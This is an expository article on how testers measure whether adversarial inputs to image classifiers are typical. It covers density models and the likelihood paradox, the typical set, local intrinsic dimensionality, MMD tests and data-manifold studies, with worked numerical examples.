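# Measuring how typical or representative adversarial test inputs are

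## What does it mean for a test input to be typical?

In the testing of machine-learning systems, typicality is how representative an input is of a stated distribution of inputs. Testers often search for failures by choosing or altering inputs until the system makes a mistake, and the resulting inputs are called adversarial inputs. Finding many of them shows that the system can fail, but not how often it will fail in use, because testers chose the inputs by searching for failures. Researchers have therefore proposed scores for how typical a test input is. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each image one label from a fixed list.

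Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, ran such a search on Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They used graphics software to render 3D models of 30 familiar objects, most of them vehicles, at random positions and rotations. The classifier labelled a school bus correctly when it was seen from the front, but not when it was flipped over or too close to the camera. People could still recognise many of the misclassified objects. The classifier also made errors on real photographs from the Internet that showed objects in odd poses.

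Suppose a carmaker wants to use this classifier, and a tester has to decide whether the failure on the overturned bus is worth fixing. Buses do overturn, but the search did not sample poses in proportion to how often they occur on roads. For the median object, the classifier got only 3.09% of the random poses right. On views of the kind common in ImageNet, it got 83.23% of the renders right. (The second figure is slightly inflated, because Alcorn and colleagues used the same check to pick their 30 models from about 100.) The objects and the classifier were the same, so the gap comes almost entirely from the choice of poses, and neither figure measures how often the classifier would fail on a road.

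### The basic quantities

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the logits are 4 for "bus", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "boat", the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The softmax confidence is the highest probability, here 0.84. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 2. The two are related but not interchangeable. If the "boat" logit rises to 2, the margin stays at 2 while the confidence falls to 0.79.

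To measure how much a search has changed an image, testers treat the image as a list of pixel values. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the old and new values, and L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value. If three values change by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, the L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04), about 0.22, and the L-infinity distance is 0.2. The two can differ much more on a whole image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, and changing each one by 0.007 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.007 and an L2 distance of about 2.7.

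In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" by changing each value by 0.007. A person sees no difference in the picture, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints. They explain the result mostly by how small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.1. An attacker who moves each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, which is five times the margin of 2 above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by about 0.1. Adversarial inputs are poor samples of other inputs because random changes would almost never match the direction the attacker chose.

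The theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial input narrowly, as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broad definition that requires only that an adversary supplied the input. The broad definition suits the study of typicality better, provided the adversary can also be a friendly tester. It then includes the overturned bus, which is not a slightly altered photograph. Gilmer and colleagues also warn against treating distance as a measure of visible difference. For most images, a sideways shift of one pixel is hard to see but produces a large change in all the usual distances.

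The AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose three attacked images have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked image has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Chance gives 0.5, and anything lower means the ranking tends to be reversed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports such a reversal in a test of separating clean images from images under a standard gradient attack with a small budget. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, so the attacked images tended to receive the higher confidence. A score for whether the prediction stays the same under mild changes, such as blur or a slight rotation,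 reached 0.83.

### Four senses of "typical"

Researchers use the word, or near-synonyms of it, for at least four properties, and an input can have one of them without the others.

To a statistician, a typical input comes from a region that holds much of the probability in the data distribution, which is the probability distribution assumed to have produced a dataset's inputs and labels. Any exact image has almost no probability of its own, so statisticians work with density, the probability per unit of volume around a point. Goodfellow and colleagues used this sense in 2014 when they described classifiers that work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points of low probability.

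"Typical" can also mean well represented in the training set, which is only a finite sample from the data distribution. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds of image and the training set is 1,000 random draws, about 37% of the kinds will be missing from it. An image of a missing kind is typical of the distribution, but the training set has no examples like it. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) traces adversarial inputs to this gap between the real distribution and the one a model learns from limited examples.

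There is no settled definition of a well-represented input. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) deliberately chose not to define good representation, and instead ranked images by five different scores and compared the rankings. The scores mostly agreed, but models classified handwritten images of the digit 1 with very high confidence even though a small perturbation could change their label, so these images looked well represented on one score and poorly represented on another. An image can also be poorly represented even if it is in the training set. One "shirt" in a set of clothing images looks like a dress, and the models seem to have memorised it as an exception. People evidently find it easier to agree on which images are odd than on which are typical. When Carlini and colleagues showed 50 people the same grids of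 nine images from one class, agreement was 80% on the least representative image and only 27% on the most representative, where guessing would give 11%.

Software testers tend to care about validity, which is whether an input belongs to the domain the system is meant to handle. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from that domain. Ordinary software can often check validity itself, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal. The overturned school bus is valid, though improbable under ImageNet's distribution and scarcely represented in its training images. Conversely, if a faulty camera has written thousands of black frames into a dataset, a black frame is probable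 and well represented there but invalid, because nobody can label it.

Validity is also separate from realism, as Riccio and Tonella point out, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look unrealistic and still be plainly a dog. It is separate from the classifier's confidence too. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes an evolutionary search that generated images from scratch against an ImageNet classifier. For 45 classes, it produced images that the classifier labelled with at least 99% confidence but that people would not recognise without a hint.

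The carmaker still needs to know whether the input is likely to occur in use. That depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will receive once people rely on it. A clear photograph of a fireboat may be probable under ImageNet's distribution, well represented in its training images and valid, but a car's camera will rarely capture one. Glare from a low sun may be common on the road but scarce in a photograph collection. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this mismatch often arises because developers usually collect balanced amounts of training data per class, even though some classes occur more often than others in the world.

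Zhao and colleagues treat likelihood in operation as a stricter requirement than naturalness, which many unlikely inputs also meet. They cite an old finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software systems would take 5,000 years of normal running to appear. A tester with a fixed budget could spend all of it on bugs like these.

### The data distribution and the adversary's distribution

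Accuracy on an ordinary test set is informative because training and test examples are assumed to be independent draws from one distribution. Goodfellow (2019) sets out this assumption in *A Research Agenda* and calls the distribution p_data. Under this assumption, if a classifier errs on 200 of 10,000 test images, 2% is a fair estimate of its error rate on further draws. Adversarial testing drops the assumption, because an adversary supplies inputs from another distribution, p_adv. In most research the two distributions stay close, because the attacker starts with a draw from p_data and then picks, from a set of permitted small changes, the one that does the most damage to the model's answer.

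The usual measure of robustness is the share of test images for which some permitted change produces an error, so it averages over the starting images and takes the worst case over the changes. Gilmer and colleagues explain that, with a perfect search for such changes, this measures the probability that a random draw from the data distribution lies within the permitted distance of a misclassified point. A robust error of 90% therefore means that 90% of the test images lie within that distance of an error, which does not imply a 90% chance of failure in use because the altered images themselves may almost never occur.

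The draws need not be independent either. In Goodfellow's example, an attacker feeds unaltered test images to a classifier with a 2% error rate until one is misclassified, which takes 50 tries on average, and then submits that image repeatedly. Out of 10,000 submissions, 9,951 are misclassified, an error rate of 99.51%. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Every image in the attack is a genuine draw from p_data, so a typicality score computed separately for each image would not detect that the sequence is atypical.

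### What testers do with a typicality score

Testers can use typicality to rank inputs, putting either the typical or the atypical ones first. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlabelled test inputs so that people label the probable failures first. It moves atypical inputs up the list because a classifier is more likely to get them wrong. A tester deciding which known failures to repair first would normally put the typical ones at the top. Atypicality alone misses inputs that lie among plenty of training examples but sit on the border between two classes, so the paper adds an ambiguity score, which compares the predicted class with the runner-up. That score alone would miss inputs that are far from all training data but still get a confident label. The combined score ranked best in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods.

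Testers also use typicality to discard tests. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) gives the standard reason, which is that invalid images cannot occur in the real world and so reveal little about a classifier's defects. This reasoning is sensible for most generated images, but not for all of them. A faulty camera can produce a black frame, which is invalid, and a system may well have to handle it.

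To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs the actual probabilities of inputs, not just a score that ranks them. Suppose a classifier fails on 17% of ordinary views of a bus and 97% of odd ones. If one bus in a hundred appears in an odd pose, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 17% + 0.01 × 97%, or about 18%. If half of them do, it is 57%. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) builds a reliability model on this principle, combining the operational profile with evidence about robustness.

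Finally, an operator may want to flag attacked inputs as they arrive. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* found that 50 misclassified adversarial inputs per class were enough for a statistical test to distinguish them from legitimate training data. But that test compares groups of inputs, and an operator usually has to judge one input at a time. The attacker can also adapt. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attack that depends on the defender's model has no fixed distribution for the defender to learn. The detector that Kalita and Singh tested has this weakness, although attacks that evade it have a much lower success rate.

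All of these uses except the last assume that inputs arrive at some rate the attacker does not control. When an attacker picks the input, a failure can be harmful even if the input has a low typicality score. Spammers compose images from scratch to get past filters, and the spam bothers recipients even though such images were once improbable. Attackers also won't limit themselves to the small perturbations that researchers study. Gilmer and colleagues note that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

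Frequency still matters against attackers who must experiment in the open. Goodfellow imagines an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool face recognition at a guarded door. If few faces can pass with such glasses and each failed attempt risks arrest, a low error rate deters the intruder. It deters much less if the intruder can buy the same software and practise at home. Zhao and colleagues exclude malicious attackers from their method because they consider a distribution over inputs a poor model of what an attacker will do.

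## Can a model of the data's probability density measure typicality?

Probability density can fail badly as a measure of typicality for images, and better density models would solve only part of the problem. To use this measure, a tester fits a density model to the training inputs, evaluates it at the test input and treats a high density as a sign of typicality. The method seems natural if a typical input is one from a region that holds much of the probability.

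### Kernel density estimation

The simplest density model puts a small bump of probability on every training input and averages the bumps. With n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ of d values each, and Gaussian bumps of width h, the estimate at a new input x is

p(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) × exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the L2 distance to the i-th training input. Suppose the training inputs are the single numbers 1, 2 and 4, and the width, known as the bandwidth, is 1. The estimate is 0.232 at 2 and 0.018 at 6, so 2 looks about 13 times as typical as 6. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the estimates become 0.302 and 0.00009, and the ratio grows to about 3,400.

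The bandwidth matters for images too. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) used kernel density to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones, measuring distances between a classifier's internal activations instead of between pixels. The best bandwidth was 3.79 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but 0.26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the attack.

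### Likelihoods and reconstruction errors

In thousands of dimensions, nearly every new image is far from every training image, so a kernel estimate on raw pixels has little nearby data to use. Researchers usually use generative models instead, which are neural networks that learn to produce new examples like the training data. Several kinds also give a density for an existing image, called its likelihood.

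An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN takes the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the logs of the probabilities the model gives to the actual values. If an image had only three values and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its likelihood would be the product, 0.01.

A flow is an invertible function f that turns an image into a list of numbers of the same length. Training makes these lists follow a simple distribution, normally a standard Gaussian, and the density of an image is then

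log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The first term is the log density of the list under the Gaussian. The second term, computed from the matrix J of f's derivatives, corrects for stretching. If f doubles the volume of the region around x, the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at f(x).

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, then rebuilds the image from it. The likelihood it assigns to an image is an average over all possible codes, which has to be approximated by sampling. The reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between the image and the rebuilt version, takes less computation. For a decoder with Gaussian noise, this error equals the negative log probability of the image given its code, up to a scale and a constant, so it ignores how probable the code is. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*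 (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Škvára and colleagues in which that conditional probability detected outliers well only when known anomalies were available for tuning the model. A tester looking for unknown kinds of odd input does not have such anomalies.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and in the process learn the direction in which the log density rises fastest. Adding up the changes in log density along a path from an image to pure noise gives the image's density. A newer method, dual score matching (Guth et al., 2025), trains a network to output the negative log density directly. It fits the network's derivatives with respect to both the noisy image and the amount of noise. Fitting the derivative with respect to the amount of noise makes densities comparable across noise levels. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse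 Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise that differs by direction.

### House numbers that outscore the training data

Likelihoods of images are often given in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 on average, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset scored 2.39. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and the density of the house-number images was higher by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. Images of one flat colour scored lower still, at 0.59.

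PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The effect runs in one direction only, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images. A tester who used the CIFAR-10 model to discard low-density images would throw away photographs of dogs and trucks before house numbers or blank squares.

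### Why the densest point is not typical

Even a perfect model would leave part of the puzzle unsolved, as a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows. Each value is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and the log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is about √3,072, or 55.4, and varies by only about 0.7 from sample to sample. In practice, no sample lands near the centre, even though the log density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm).

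In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 2^−3,072 times the volume, so almost no samples fall near the centre despite the higher density there. In an illustration by Nalisnick and colleagues, the centre is a uniform grey image, and the samples never look like it.

Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, which contains the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average over the distribution. This average is the distribution's entropy, H. A single input belongs to the typical set if

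|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. For the Gaussian this becomes ½ × |3,072 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell of radius 55.4. The left side is 1,536 at the centre and usually a few dozen for a sample.

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) turn this definition into a test for a batch of M inputs. They estimate H by averaging the negative log-likelihood over the training set, take the same average over the batch, and use the absolute difference as the score. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for many batches of M images drawn from held-out data. Unlike a plain cut-off on density, this test also rejects inputs whose density is too high.

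The test fixed the best-known failure, at least for batches. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, compared with about 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, it flagged only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate the two.

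This is expected, because the test reduces each image to one number. In the Gaussian example, an input with 55.4 in one position and 0 in the other 3,071 passes because it has the log density of a usual sample, although the distribution would essentially never produce it. The test can therefore provide evidence that an input is atypical, but only weak evidence that it is typical.

### What the models reward

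The typical set explains how house numbers can have a high density under a model that never generates them, but not why house numbers in particular score so well. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but the values in SVHN vary less, so its images sit closer to the middle of the distribution. If the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, a dataset with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 has a higher average log density than the model's own samples, by 3,072 × 0.2 / 2, or about 307 nats. As this account predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets.

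Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the explanation by adding faint noise to the SVHN house numbers. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 256. (The paper calls 0.0064 the variance, but the change in pixel variance it reports is consistent only with a standard deviation of 0.0064.) The noisy SVHN images still varied much less than CIFAR-10, yet their likelihood under Glow was lower. Overall variance therefore can't be the whole explanation. Variation between neighbouring pixels could still be important, because these pixels are nearly equal in photographs and a density model may penalise even slight noise in their differences. Either way, testers have reason to be wary of the score, because barely visible noise affected it more than the difference between a truck and a house number.

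Lu and colleagues propose that deep networks assign higher density to simpler images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models and compared each ranking with how well the images compress as JPEG files. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 for an improved PixelCNN and 0.76 for a diffusion model trained with dual score matching, a newer way of estimating density. The pattern therefore persists with the newer method. One network, DINOv2, did not show this pattern on enlarged CIFAR-10 images but did on larger photographs.

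The true density may well be higher for simple images, so a model that assigns them higher density is not necessarily wrong. But Lu and colleagues also retrained models on a single image, the most complex one in the training set by the models' own ranking, so the new training data contained no simple images. The new rankings of the test images still had a correlation with the original ones of at least 0.84 for Glow and at least 0.94 for the autoregressive model iGPT. The improved PixelCNN was an exception, at 0.13. Glow's and iGPT's rankings barely changed when the training set shrank from 50,000 images to one, so they can't be very informative about that training set.

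Corrections can put the two datasets back in the expected order. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of training images, then computes its likelihood. The correction still works when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with the stored images rather than from the density model. The problem may also be mostly limited to images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes it as rare in tabular data.

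### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that even an exactly correct model gives densities that depend on how the input is written down. This is because density is probability per unit of volume, and rewriting the input can change volumes. Suppose the brightness x of a pixel is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a file format stores z = x² instead, the density of z is 1/(2x). That is 5 for a pixel of brightness 0.1 and 0.56 for one of brightness 0.9, so the darker pixel now looks nine times as typical, even though the pixels and their probabilities haven't changed.

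An invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some such change can turn the density into almost any positive continuous score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an odd one without changing the overall distribution. The typical-set test has the same weakness, because one change of coordinates makes the distribution uniform on a cube, where every input has the same density and therefore passes.

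Their argument assumes that whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded. A tester who rejects this assumption and treats pixel values as the right coordinates for images would need to justify that choice. Pixel values depend on camera settings and file formats, which nobody chose with typicality in mind.

Coordinates taken from a classifier's internal features also have problems. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs with a score that fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats. In a larger model, keeping only the feature directions that were best for detecting one set of foreign images made the score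 worse at detecting other sets.

Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in the ratio of two densities, one for ordinary data and one for a background of possible anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the tester has to specify what the anomalies look like, and the quality of the score depends on that guess. A change of coordinates also preserves the probability of a whole region, which matters for weighting failures by how often their inputs occur, but someone has to choose the regions.

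### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours around an input grows with distance, which can differ even between inputs with equally many neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block, so the growth rate gives the dimension. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the input, local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of r × F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to zero. Smoothly stretching the space changes the density at a point but not this limit.

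Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours, with r_k the largest:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) × Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Suppose one input has its four nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has them at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. Both have four neighbours within distance 4, so a simple count gives them the same density. But the estimated dimension is 1.7 for the first input and 8.5 for the second, because the second input's neighbours are all close to the outer edge, as they tend to be in high-dimensional space.

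Ma and colleagues construct an example of this with one adversarial input and one normal input. Both have 50 nearby neighbours, a mean neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, so none of these three density measures can tell them apart. Their estimated dimensions differ, at 4.36 for the adversarial input and 1.53 for the normal one. Ma and colleagues expect such a gap because an attack can move an image in any direction, including the many in which real images hardly vary. Whether adversarial inputs actually leave the surface on which the data lie is a separate question.

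Their detector estimates the dimension at every layer of a classifier, using about 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 clean images. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and attacked examples then classifies the input from these estimates. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 for a strong optimisation-based attack, compared with 0.91 for kernel density. For a simple one-step attack, the detector scored 0.82 and kernel density scored 0.65.

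These results are good evidence that dimension carries information that density lacks, but they don't show that it measures how typical an image is. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images could be distinguished only in the classifier's last layers, and most clearly in its output probabilities. So the score seems to describe how the classifier responds to an image more than where the image lies among other images. The detector also learned from attacked examples, which a tester looking for new kinds of failure may not have. Ma and colleagues report that an attack designed to lower the estimated dimension nearly always failed, but they left attacks that aim for high-confidence errors to future work.

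### Testing a whole set of inputs

The typical-set test worked much better on batches of ten images than on batches of two, and some recent work focuses on batches. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats misleading likelihoods as a limitation of density scores. It compares batches using many values from inside a density model instead of one overall likelihood.

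A widely used way to compare two sets without fitting a density is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²). For a set of x's and a set of y's,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across the sets as within them, so MMD² is near zero. With σ = 1, the sets {0, 1} and {3, 4} have an average similarity of 0.80 within each set and 0.04 between them, so MMD² is about 1.53.

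A permutation test checks whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools the inputs, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, recomputes the MMD and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of splits whose MMD is at least as large as the observed one. The four numbers above allow only six splits, and two of them (the original and the same split with the sets swapped) reach 1.53, so the p-value is 1/3 however far apart the sets are.

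MMD and the typical-set test can disagree. In the 2019 experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave pictures of letters the same range of likelihoods as clothing. The typical-set test flagged 1% of batches of ten letters, while an MMD test with a kernel built from the same model flagged 100%. For handwritten digits, the typical-set test flagged 100% and the MMD test flagged 27%.

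A small p-value indicates that two sets differ somewhere but doesn't identify which inputs are responsible, so a tester with 1,000 generated images can't use it to decide which to keep. A large p-value doesn't show that any particular image is typical, because a few very odd ones may hardly change the averages. MMD also ignores which altered input came from which original. If an attack moved 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, the set {0, 1} would be unchanged and the MMD would be exactly zero, although both inputs had moved.

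Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore measure individual movement separately. They use MMD with 1,000 permutations to compare 1,000 clean digits with their attacked versions inside small networks. They also record how far each image moves and whether its clean original is still among the ten nearest clean images. In networks trained against one type of attack, the original was still among the ten nearest for 77% of images at a medium attack strength but only 30% at the highest.

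However, a test on a whole set can detect Goodfellow's attacker, who submits one misclassified test image repeatedly. Identical images have an average similarity of exactly 1, far higher than the average between ordinary images, so MMD can detect the repetition once there are enough submissions to compare.

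## Do adversarial inputs lie outside the data distribution?

Adversarial changes to pixels nearly always move an image away from the data distribution, but so do random changes of the same size. Whether a classifier also fails on inputs that stay within the distribution matters more to a tester, and the evidence on this conflicts.

### The data manifold

Researchers usually discuss this question in terms of the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on or near which they assume real data lie. For example, an image of the letter A on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. If the font is fixed and the letter can only shift in two directions, slant in two directions, change size and rotate, six numbers determine all 784 values. The possible images then form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The six numbers are the image's latent code, and the function that draws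 the image from them is called a decoder.

Almost every direction leads off such a surface. If a random change has length 1, the part along a flat k-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space has a length of about √(k/n). For the letter A this is √(6/784), or 0.09, so faint random noise moves the image almost perpendicularly off the manifold. *MAD* (Elbrächter, Alberti and Santacesaria, 2025) likewise describes noise as small variation in off-manifold directions. Real photographs contain some sensor noise, so they lie near the manifold but not exactly on it.

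### Low likelihood as early evidence

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that adversarial inputs fool classifiers because they mostly lie in low-probability regions, where there are few training examples. They trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 to estimate image likelihoods, and attacked test images by changing each pixel value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale. They then compared each image's likelihood with those of N training images. The image's p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), where T is the number of training images whose likelihood is no higher than its own. With 50,000 training images, a T of 499 gives a p-value of about 0.01. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, while attacked images had lower likelihoods. The difference was smaller for two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

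However, random noise also lowered the likelihood, without reducing accuracy as much. Low likelihood may therefore reflect noise in general rather than whatever makes an image adversarial.

Song and colleagues also built a defence that replaces each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. It raised accuracy from 32% to 70% against the strongest attack they tried on CIFAR-10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described an attack that cut the accuracy of a classifier using this defence to 9%. This result is stronger evidence against the defence than against the claim about where attacked images lie.

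### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, directly measured how far attacked images lie from the data manifold. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, slants, sizes and rotations. Because they had written the decoder that generated the images, they could search for the image on the manifold closest to any attacked letter, keeping the font and letter fixed. The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved the letter almost perpendicularly to the manifold, by a distance about equal to the length of the change.

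Nobody knows the decoder for real handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each EMNIST digit by a flat surface through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from the adversarial image to this surface again matched the length of the change.

A random change would have given nearly the same result, though. With 50 dimensions out of 784, the perpendicular part of a random change is √(1 − 50/784), or 97%, of its length. These measurements show that ordinary attacks don't follow the manifold, but they don't show that attacks leave it more directly than noise does. The method also needs the original image, as Stutz and colleagues point out, so a tester can't use it to score an image of unknown origin.

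They do give a reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold. A well-trained classifier's loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training minimises) is close to zero on the manifold around a typical image. If the loss is constant along the manifold, it increases most steeply in the direction perpendicular to it, and most attacks follow the direction of steepest increase. The argument fails wherever the classifier makes mistakes on the manifold.

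### Searching along the manifold

To find such mistakes, Stutz and colleagues changed the latent code instead of the pixels. They converted an image x with label y into its code z, then looked for the change ζ that solves

maximise loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no value of ζ larger than 0.3

where f is the classifier and dec is the decoder. For the real datasets, they trained one VAE-GAN per class. This is a variational autoencoder combined with a second network that learns to tell its outputs from real images. Errors were significantly harder to find this way than by changing pixels, and the changes were meaningful ones, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On EMNIST, the resulting images were closer to the estimated manifold than ordinary adversarial inputs were.

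Stutz and colleagues call these failures generalisation errors because the images, like those that cause ordinary test errors, have a non-zero probability under the data distribution. To check this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The link between test error and on-manifold attack success was weaker for clothing images, which the VAE-GANs modelled less well.

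A generalisation error in this sense need not be common. Stutz and colleagues note that the search selects for hard images regardless of how probable they are. The image of the overturned school bus would lie on any reasonable manifold of photographs but would still be rare.

### SineNet, where the manifold is known

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a task whose true labels they could also recompute after every change. The classifier must decide whether a curve crosses itself. In the SineNet version of the dataset, a program turns a random latent code into 100 points on a curve, computes from the points whether the curve crosses itself, and draws the curve as a 60 × 60 pixel image.

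ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, was trained on 66,355,200 curves, about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. A pixel attack with an L2 distance of at most 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The most effective attack on the latent code, which kept the search on the manifold, cut accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger latent changes were less effective, partly because they often made the curve easier to classify.

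The latent and pixel attacks have limits in different units, so the comparison isn't exact. Kindermans and Staats therefore repeated the pixel attack on a new classifier, trained on curves with random noise added to the pixels. The noise thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Its typical length was 4.8, 32 times that of the attack. Accuracy under attack rose to 92.84%, so the error rate was 92% lower than for the first classifier.

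This second result is weaker evidence about the cause, because training with noise could make a classifier less sensitive to small changes for reasons unrelated to the manifold. An input can also be adversarial without being improbable, since the attack remained much more effective than random noise of the same length even though both kinds of altered image were equally likely under the noisy distribution.

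The remaining errors tended to be near a boundary between true labels. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each latent code had to move before the true label changed. The smallest distance they tried was enough for only 6% of ordinary curves, compared with 53% of the curves the classifier got wrong without any attack. Errors from the latent attack were in between. Pixel attacks on the first classifier succeeded on almost any curve, however easy.

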